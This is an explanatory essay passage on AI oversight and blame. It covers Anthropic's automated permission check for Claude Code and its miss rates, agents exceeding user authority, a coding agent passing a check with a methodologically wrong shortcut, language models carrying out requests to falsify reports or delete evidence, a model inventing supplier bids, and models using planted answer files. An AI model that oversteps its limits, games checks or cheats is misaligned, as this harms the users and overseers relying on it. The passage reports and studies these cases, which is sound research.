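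A tired user can also turn a single approval into a standing permission by clicking "don't ask again". By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either done this for commands or turned the prompts off entirely. Others write rules that let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything. After that, no prompt gives them a chance to reconsider. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that tools should not treat it as a lasting preference.

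Writing good rules in advance is also difficult. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own rules about acceptable consequences. The rules stopped fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than either alternative did. Most of these actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. This supports Anthropic's finding that people often approve actions they should stop.

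### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and permission prompts interrupt users and limit how much work the agent can do. The company says that among its business customers, auto-mode users produce about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). It designed the comparison, commissioned the testers and reported the findings itself.

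The workspace was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrongly approved command could not have harmed them. A developer who sees a command to delete her own company's customer records may pay more attention. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real dangers may be more subtle. Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figures are unlikely to apply to ordinary work.

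The most important number missing from the study is how many safe commands the check would have blocked. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but been useless. In a separate Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the cases cannot show how the check handles dangers that nobody noticed.

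Under the formula for reviewers' errors, a check with *c* = 89% and *w* = 0.4% reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about 0.45% of actions are dangerous. If ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the check would stop about nine of them and wrongly block about 40 safe actions. It could still be worthwhile, because the agent can usually just try again after a wrong block, whereas one dangerous command could destroy a database. But the 89% and 0.4% rates come from different tests of different versions of the check, so this example is only a rough guide.

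The number of blocks does not show whether the check works well. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the check does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if each session had 25 actions and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones, about 10% of sessions would include a wrong block even if no action was dangerous (1 − 0.996²⁵). Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

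Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the test's result in real work, but an AI model graded the harm, and users were not assigned to a mode at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how often harm occurred in either mode overall.

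### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published while manual approval was still the default, reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns*, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

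In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary, moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, since a user who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt and has less need to interrupt it. The company argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

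But an interruption rate does not show whether people intervene at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason has much to do with stopping a dangerous command. In The Decoder's less favourable interpretation of the same data, experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the beginning.

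Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can help a user who isn't watching, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. If Kiro's developers had relied on it to ask when in doubt, it might still have deleted the environment, because it may have detected no uncertainty about its plan.

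Developers who supervise an agent by watching it can prevent harm only if the danger is visible in time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. Half of respondents said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely mentally demanding.

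### The fruit-fly analysis

Some failures involve no dangerous command. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. The scientists set up tasks, ran the agents, and examined the results and records afterwards, rather than approving each action.

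One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then combined the averages. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number. Their lead researcher, called Ryo in the paper, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

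A person reviewing commands would probably have approved this, since reading a file and calculating an average are harmless. An automated check for destructive actions would have had no reason to block it either. To spot the problem, someone had to know how biologists analyse such data and have time to read the agent's work.

Reading everything is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Ryo preferred to look for a few signs that an analysis had gone wrong. In a task about walking flies, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If the lines did not alternate, there was an earlier mistake. The plot could still look plausible when the agent had placed every label one video frame too early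 or too late.

The laboratory also debated how much to specify before an agent started. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, sometimes badly. Detailed ones required the scientists to work out much of the answer themselves. (The wording of instructions can also affect how honestly an agent behaves.)

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, observe what it does, control it, and intervene in time. These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. Passi and Singh think the companies that build agents concentrate on intervention because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done. They did their fieldwork in a laboratory that had the expertise and a reason to inspect agents closely. If reviewing an agent's method was difficult there,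 it is probably harder for a developer with a deadline.

### Responsibility when a check replaces the approver

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a project, and the agent deletes a table in a shared database that a colleague needs. Under manual approval, the developer would have clicked "approve" and formally authorised the deletion. But if such prompts catch only one dangerous command in seven, the click is weak evidence that the developer understood the risk. Passi and Singh warn that users who must supervise agents without the means to do so can become moral crumple zones.

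When the automated check reviews a command, the developer never sees it and so cannot be blamed for approving it carelessly. More of the responsibility falls on the people who decided how the check works.

Anthropic made one of these decisions when it accepted missing more dangerous actions in order to block fewer safe ones. In its tests of the earlier version, the quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of real cases of agents overstepping and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%. Like the cut-offs in VioGén, this setting determines how much danger users face. Anthropic had good reasons for its choice, since users who are blocked too often may turn the check off. But it chose knowingly, and for everyone who keeps the default, so it is partly responsible for the dangerous actions that get through.

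In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred consent from the user's words. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It would be unfair to say that this user authorised the result, because the instruction was vague and someone else designed the software that interpreted it as consent.

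The user still has responsibilities. Baum and colleagues' idea of strict moral answerability applies to the person who sets an agent's terms. A developer who points an agent at a live database has set the most important term, while a developer who only keeps the default settings on a practice project has set very few. The employer can be answerable too, because its administrators can choose the approval mode for everyone and decide which systems agents can reach.

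Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production. This is partly sensible, because customers know better than Anthropic which of their systems are critical. But Anthropic's own test suggests that returning to ordinary permission prompts would offer little protection. Reviewers would need fewer requests, a clear description of what each command will do, and enough time to refuse. The cases that the check sends back to users after repeated blocks may be better suited to human review, since they are rarer and more likely to be dangerous, though a user who has not looked at the session for an hour would first have to work out what the agent has been doing.

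An employer can prevent the worst outcomes without relying on human or automated review by withholding the permissions that make them possible. An agent without permission to delete the live database cannot delete it, even if the developer is not watching and the automated check fails. If the employer grants that permission for convenience, it shares responsibility for any resulting deletion, whichever person or program was supposed to stop it.

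## Experiments on people who delegate cheating to machines

A user who asks a coding agent to "clean up" a project may be surprised by the result, but someone else might give an equally vague instruction to get a result they would rather not request openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this possibility in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). They paid people to report die rolls and let some of them hand the reporting to a machine.

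### Ten die rolls

Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so a reported 6 paid six cents whatever the real roll was. Everyone saw the same sequence: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. The stakes were tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

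In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the machine, and the figures for this study cover only them and the people who weren't offered one.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | People (study 1; study 2) | Honest | 95% intervals |
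|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 152; 205 | 95% | 90–98%; 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | Chose a number to report for each of the six possible rolls | 142; 104 | About 75% | 67–81%; 67–84% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | 150; 103 | About 50% | 43–60%; 37–58% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153; 99 | About 15% | 8–19%; 10–25% |

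"The degree of cheating can be enormous," Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. Her description fits the number of people who cheated, but none of them could gain more than 25 cents.

The machine was a simple program. If a participant turned the dial to "maximize profit", it changed the reports until they added up to 60, which is ten sixes. A participant who gave the machine explicit rules could get the same result by telling it to report 6 for every roll, but far fewer people asked for false reports when they had to spell them out.

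Even with explicit rules, honesty was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness therefore cannot explain all of the 80-point difference between using the dial and reporting without a machine. Handing over the task, or deciding all the reports in advance, seems to have had an effect too.

### Deniability and other explanations

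According to the researchers, people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has plainly asked for a lie. But one who chooses "maximize profit" has named a goal that people often pursue honestly, so they can deny, even to themselves, having asked for the false reports the machine produces.

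Participants in the first study were randomly assigned to a method, so the difference cannot be due to dishonest people preferring the vaguer ones. The possible outcomes do not explain it either, because every method allowed both honest and heavily inflated reports. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who choose an AI to act for them, assumes that delegation changes which actions are possible but not how bad people feel about them. The die-roll results suggest that a realistic model would need to include those feelings, or something else about how people give instructions.

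The dial's exact wording does not seem to have mattered much. The researchers got similar results with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". But neither version mentioned lying. A more direct test of deniability would be to label a setting "report false rolls". If deniability is the reason, many fewer people should choose that setting.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain participants' choice of training examples. A separate group predicted what a machine trained on each set would do, and their most common predictions were correct. Participants who used the dial read an explanation and watched an animation, but some may still have been unsure what the middle settings did.

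The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. General carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since about 75% of the people with explicit rules entered all six honest numbers, which would happen by chance once in 46,656 attempts. But careful participants who found the dial confusing may have chosen a middle setting because it looked moderate. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people, but a middle setting inflates those numbers too.

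Default effects may also have influenced the results. The researchers do not say in the article where the dial was initially set. If it started anywhere except "maximize accuracy", people who left it alone would have counted as cheating. A repeat of the experiment could start the dial at a random position and ask participants to predict the ten reports before confirming their choice.

Participants might also have thought that "maximize profit" was allowed because the researchers had offered it. In that case, they would not have thought they were doing anything wrong, so they would not have needed an excuse. The researchers asked about guilt and other feelings but found no clear pattern, so the evidence for deniability comes mainly from what people chose.

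A third study makes the explanation less certain. It asked 390 people to write instructions in plain language, as vaguely as they liked. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for dishonest reports, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, still far below the 85% for the dial. Being able to give a vague instruction is evidently not enough to make most people cheat. People may find a ready-made "profit" setting more tempting than writing the request themselves. But these participants also reported the rolls themselves and watched examples of honest and dishonest instructions, so comparing them with people in the earlier studies is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

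These experiments are strong evidence that the way people instruct a machine affects how many of them cheat. They are weaker evidence about why.

### Human and machine agents

The researchers gave the plain-language instructions to a large language model, at first OpenAI's GPT-4, and to 975 people. The people could earn five cents for each report that matched what the instruction's writer had wanted, up to 50 cents. If the writer wanted ten sixes, a person who reported honestly matched only the two real sixes and could earn 10 cents.

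People and models both nearly always reported honestly when instructed to. When the instruction asked for full cheating, meaning a six every time, the models complied about 95% of the time. People complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across this task and a later one about taxes, and many reported honestly instead. The result was similar when the researchers gave models the instructions written for people, and vice versa, so the difference was not caused by people writing more clearly to machines.

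People were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. Replacing human agents with these models would still produce more dishonest reports, because the models would refuse less often. People requested full cheating in about 14 of every 100 instructions they wrote for a machine. The models would carry out about 13 of those 14, while human agents would carry out about four to six.

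In the tax experiment, cheating meant less money for a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers excluded 298 of the 993 people they recruited as likely bots or because their instructions made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, which suggests that they also comply with requests to cheat outside the dice task. However, everyone wrote instructions in plain language, so the experiment does not test whether a vague goal increases tax evasion.

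### Which warnings worked

The researchers tried the same requests on four models in January 2025. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of 55 requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then added one of three warnings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a statement that misreporting the rolls is dishonest
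- a ban on misreporting them "under any circumstances"

The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the message worked best. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the warnings, but the three newer models still complied with most requests to cheat unless the ban was at the end of the message. In the tax experiment, any warning at the end of the message made most models mostly honest, but not Llama.

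Someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, but the company running the software can attach it automatically. This is fairly easy for a tax-software company, which knows what a false declaration looks like. The maker of a general assistant would have to anticipate every task in which users might cheat, so the researchers doubt that such bans can be used widely.

### Later tests on other models

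These compliance rates are for four models from 2023 and 2024, and a test of newer models gave very uneven results. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) told 16 models to monitor messages at an invented company, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages suggested that the chief executive had badly hurt an employee who was about to report fraud. He then ordered the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

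Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs. The other 12 models complied in five to ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out almost every request to falsify die rolls, so a model's obedience in one task is a poor guide to its obedience in another. A model may refuse to cover up a violent crime but treat inflating a payment of a few cents as minor. Every run used the same prompt, so different wording might change the results.

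Anthropic (2026) uses the term "harmful compliance" for cases in which a model follows a harmful request. A model given a vague goal may also choose a harmful method that nobody asked for. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is designed to distinguish these cases. Each of its 40 scenarios has one version in which the model must achieve a particular outcome and another that only states an ideal performance target. Afterwards, models often judged that the actions they had taken to meet the target were unethical.

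The company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to make more money than its competitors. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. This shows what one current model can do with a profit goal. To find out how much the wording of the instruction mattered, Andon Labs would have to run the same simulation with an instruction to make money honestly.

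Some models also take shortcuts when nobody has mentioned profit. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gave several 2026 models difficult tasks and left a file containing the answer where they could access it. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says the models cheated at rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The instructions did not explicitly forbid using the file, so some of this might be better described as taking an unintended hint.

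None of these tests repeats the dial experiment, because they measure what models do, not what people ask for. *Replication Report* reanalysed the original data from a study more similar to the dial experiment, in which Leib and colleagues found that advice to cheat increased dishonest behaviour by about 15%, and it confirmed the main results. An independent test of the dial would need new participants and a different team. Köbis's second study had new participants but was run by the same team.

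### Who is responsible for the result of a vague goal

The designer of an interface can influence how many people cheat without forcing anyone to. A company that offers customers a "maximize profit" setting for their tax returns should therefore expect more false returns than if customers had to state what to declare. It can test this before launch, and if it finds a large effect and keeps the setting, it shares responsibility for the false returns.

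Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim ignorance, and always giving people the option to do the task themselves. In the plain-language experiments, participants tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, and 74% said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future.

The person who sets the goal is still responsible if they could foresee how the machine would achieve it. This was easy to foresee in the die-roll task, because the rolls were fixed and the only way to earn more was to report them falsely. A participant who understood this and chose "maximize profit" had the control and knowledge that moral responsibility usually requires, so never explicitly telling the machine to lie would be a poor excuse.

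A shop owner who tells an agent to make more money is in a different position, because there are many honest ways to do that. The owner may not expect the agent to invent supplier bids and would deserve less blame the first time. But an owner who learns about the invented bids and leaves the instruction unchanged can foresee that the agent will invent more.

Using a machine may not protect a person's reputation either. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. People considered an unfair division less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it.

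A designer could make it harder for users to claim ignorance by showing them the result before it takes effect. In the die-roll experiment, the screen could have displayed each real roll beside the number the machine was about to report. Users often approve an agent's actions without reading them, so the preview would have to be short, such as "rolled 1, reporting 6". Anyone who saw that and confirmed it would know they were asking for a lie.

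## Experiments on whom people blame

Arizona prosecutors charged only the safety driver after the Tempe crash, while a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash involving Autopilot. The two crashes differed in too many ways to show what makes people blame an operator, a machine or a company, so researchers invent cases and change one detail at a time.

In a *vignette experiment*, participants read a short account of an accident or mistake and judge the people and organisations involved. Researchers write versions of the account that differ in one feature and randomly assign each participant one of them. For example, half the participants might read that the bank's loan officer had the nurse's payslips on her screen, and the other half that she did not. If the first group blames the officer more, the payslips are the likely reason.

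These experiments measure public judgement, but they cannot show who is responsible, because most people may be unfair or overlook something important. They are also an imperfect guide to verdicts, since real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with one another.

The form of the question also affects how people assign blame. Participants usually rate each party separately, often from 0 to 100, so they can blame both the driver and the carmaker heavily. The Florida jurors had to divide 100% of the blame between the driver and Tesla, so any share they gave to Tesla reduced the driver's.

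### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one kind of case, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into a pedestrian. In another, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing.

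When only the secondary driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, by about 64 points out of 100 in the first study. It made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Short descriptions, repeated | 382 | 17.5 points |
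| 3. The car has to hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Newspaper articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The first study also included a car with two machine drivers. Participants gave a machine in the primary role 68 points when the secondary driver was another machine, but only 57 for the same action when the secondary driver was a person. The researchers conclude that a human driver's presence reduces the machine's blame. Part of the drop could have a simpler explanation. If one company built both machine drivers, participants may have held it responsible for both mistakes. This would not explain why they blamed the person more than the machine in a shared car.

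The fifth study is the best guide to American opinion, and it found a very small difference in blame. Of 40 demographic groups, 33 blamed the person more, but the groups overlap, so these are not 33 independent results.

Participants did not simply blame whoever had the last chance to act. When both drivers made mistakes, the effect of being the secondary driver ranged across studies from lowering the rating by 7 points to raising it by 2.

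### Drivers who had little chance to react

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022, Scientific Reports) tested whether people blame a driver less if the driver is less able to respond. The study analysed answers from 238 people. Each read that a car had driven itself successfully for a long time before suddenly asking the driver, Robyn, to take over. Robyn failed to do so and the car crashed. In different versions, Robyn had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

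Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They still gave Robyn about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 points more than its manufacturer. When a participant rated Robyn's ability 10 points lower, their responsibility rating was typically less than one point lower, and at most about two points lower within the margin of error. Whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had been daydreaming also made no significant difference. The public might therefore have had little more sympathy for Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, if she had put her phone away and then lost concentration.

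The researchers regard these judgements as unreasonable because responsibility should match a person's ability to control the outcome. But they asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident", and intended this to cover several meanings of the word. Someone thinking of role responsibility could give Robyn a high rating without contradiction, however difficult the job was. Many participants explained that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car and had chosen to use it. Distraction can also be a reason to hold the driver less responsible, because it reduces their ability to respond, or more responsible, because it can itself be a failure of duty.

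More than half the participants never drove partly automated cars, and the researchers did not tell them how badly people supervise machines. The few who mentioned human limitations held Robyn less responsible, so telling others about these limitations might change their judgements too.

### Radiologists who contradict an AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. Some read a version without AI, while others read that an AI had found the problem or had also missed it.

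In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI found it.

The harsher judgement may be justified, because a radiologist who sees an AI's warning has a better chance of finding the bleed. But the more false alarms the AI raises, the weaker the evidence each warning provides. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of these and 95 of the others. Only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are then correct, so a good radiologist has to dismiss most of them. Jurors would never hear about the 95 false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed, because those patients have no reason to sue.

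Giving jurors the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise treat AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right. A low error rate may also have made it seem reasonable to rely on the AI's negative result.

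Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. In a second experiment on the brain-bleed case, 282 people read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had disagreed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist had also read it beforehand, and so had formed an independent opinion but missed the bleed twice, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

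### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

A radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI has made a mistake about a fact. Choosing a treatment involves more discretion, and either choice can turn out badly.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new groups, including German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

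Both teams found that people considered it least reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose. But a doctor who does this also gives the patient a non-standard dose, which people may dislike for its own sake. The AI's influence is easier to see if the dose stays the same. The table shows average ratings from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable):

| Participants | Standard dose, following AI | Standard dose, against AI | Non-standard dose, following AI | Non-standard dose, against AI |
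|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

The AI's support made either dose seem 1.22 points more reasonable to Americans in 2020, and only 0.42 points more reasonable in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the original pattern reappeared, but following the AI protected the doctor much less than before. The two surveys recruited participants through different companies and excluded different shares of them, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

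German doctors generally judged their fictional colleague more leniently. The AI's support clearly affected their judgments only when the dose was non-standard, and other Germans' judgments only when it was standard. Most average ratings were well above the scale's midpoint, so these participants considered even a doctor who had ignored the AI fairly reasonable.

### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

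Bernstein's jurors could find only radiologists liable. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants could also blame organisations. In the scenario, a hospital's AI wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated how responsible they thought the AI was, as well as the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

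In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse was in the loop (with the power to approve), on the loop (with the power to intervene), or out of the loop (with no control once the system was running). Ratings were almost the same whether the nurse was in or on the loop, though engineers and lawyers often treat these two powers as very different. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the ratings of all three human parties. The nurse's ratings changed by far the most, by more than 1.39 standard deviations.

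The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed its control over the AI. A well-designed system responded to the considerations that people at the hospital thought important, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse any less. The design had a much weaker influence than whether the nurse had a role, explaining only about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and the board.

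### How responsible operators feel

Operators also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people each oversee ten flights of a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI either left all six available or disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available on the first nine flights, but every action on the tenth led to a crash.

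People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less. Responses did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions. The researchers conclude that a designer can remove bad options without weakening an operator's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

However, the group with one option also made better decisions than the other three groups, which were about equally accurate. Those three groups would therefore have crashed more drones through their own choices, which might explain why they felt more responsible. Comparing people who had crashed the same number of drones could separate the two explanations.

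Participants with one option could reject it, but they seldom did. Rejecting it was a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. In all groups, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, even though most philosophers do not consider current software a moral agent. An operator who sees the AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume that it has already considered the ethics of a decision.

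### Why the results differ

One reason is that different parties made the mistake. Participants in Awad's experiments blamed the machine more than the person when only the machine had intervened wrongly. Similarly, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. They blamed the AI more than the user, and rated its ability to foresee the result at 68 out of 100, compared with 38 for the user. The user had given a harmless-sounding instruction, whereas Robyn had failed at a specific task.

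People also seem to consider what the operator could have known when they assign blame. Jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when an AI had given a correct warning, and participants blamed the user who could not easily foresee the hacking less than they blamed the AI. Beckers and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but participants may have thought the distracted drivers were at fault for not knowing what was happening.

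*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites experiments by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested, so it is risky to conclude from Awad's studies that people generally excuse machines. The same paper cites research in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm but expected developers to pay more. Someone can blame an operator most and still think the company should compensate the victim.

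### What juries need to hear

Awad and colleagues fear that juries will excuse carmakers when a driver has also made a mistake, leaving the companies too little reason to improve their cars, so they suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. Those rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a difference of 2.6 points in the national sample is weak evidence that juries will be so lenient. The Florida jury also made Tesla pay heavily, although the driver was mostly at fault.

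The radiology experiments suggest that courts could let jurors hear more specific information, such as how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, and whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing its result. Jurors could then judge how strong the warning was instead of assuming that a correct one should have been obvious. Without this information, hindsight can make the mistake look worse. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it.

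### Defensive agreement with a machine

*Defensive agreement* means following a machine against one's own judgement to avoid blame. Unlike automation bias, it can affect people who have checked the evidence and think the machine is wrong. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer may be able to find an ignored warning years later.

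A radiologist who believes a flagged scan is normal can order another test at little legal risk. The patient then bears the worry and discomfort, and someone pays for the test. In the invented example above, a radiologist who accepted every flag would send 95 healthy patients per 1,000 for unnecessary tests. In the review formula, this radiologist corrects none of the AI's false alarms, so the hospital pays for a review that cannot reduce them.

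The pressure is weaker when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, because ordering another test is legally safer. A doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose has no such safe option, since either dose might cause harm. Agreeing with the AI can therefore help protect that doctor, whichever dose it recommends.

These experiments show that doctors have some reason to agree with an AI to protect themselves from lawsuits, but they don't measure how often doctors do this. Bernstein told the managed-care journal AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. Radiologists could make these errors because they trust the AI, fear a lawsuit, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by telling a random half of radiologists that the hospital will keep the AI's flags on record, then counting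 how many false alarms each group accepts.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure by having radiologists record their opinion before they see the AI's, much as Ujué Agudo suggested for Spanish police officers. This takes more time per scan, but it gives radiologists who disagree with the AI some evidence that they looked carefully.

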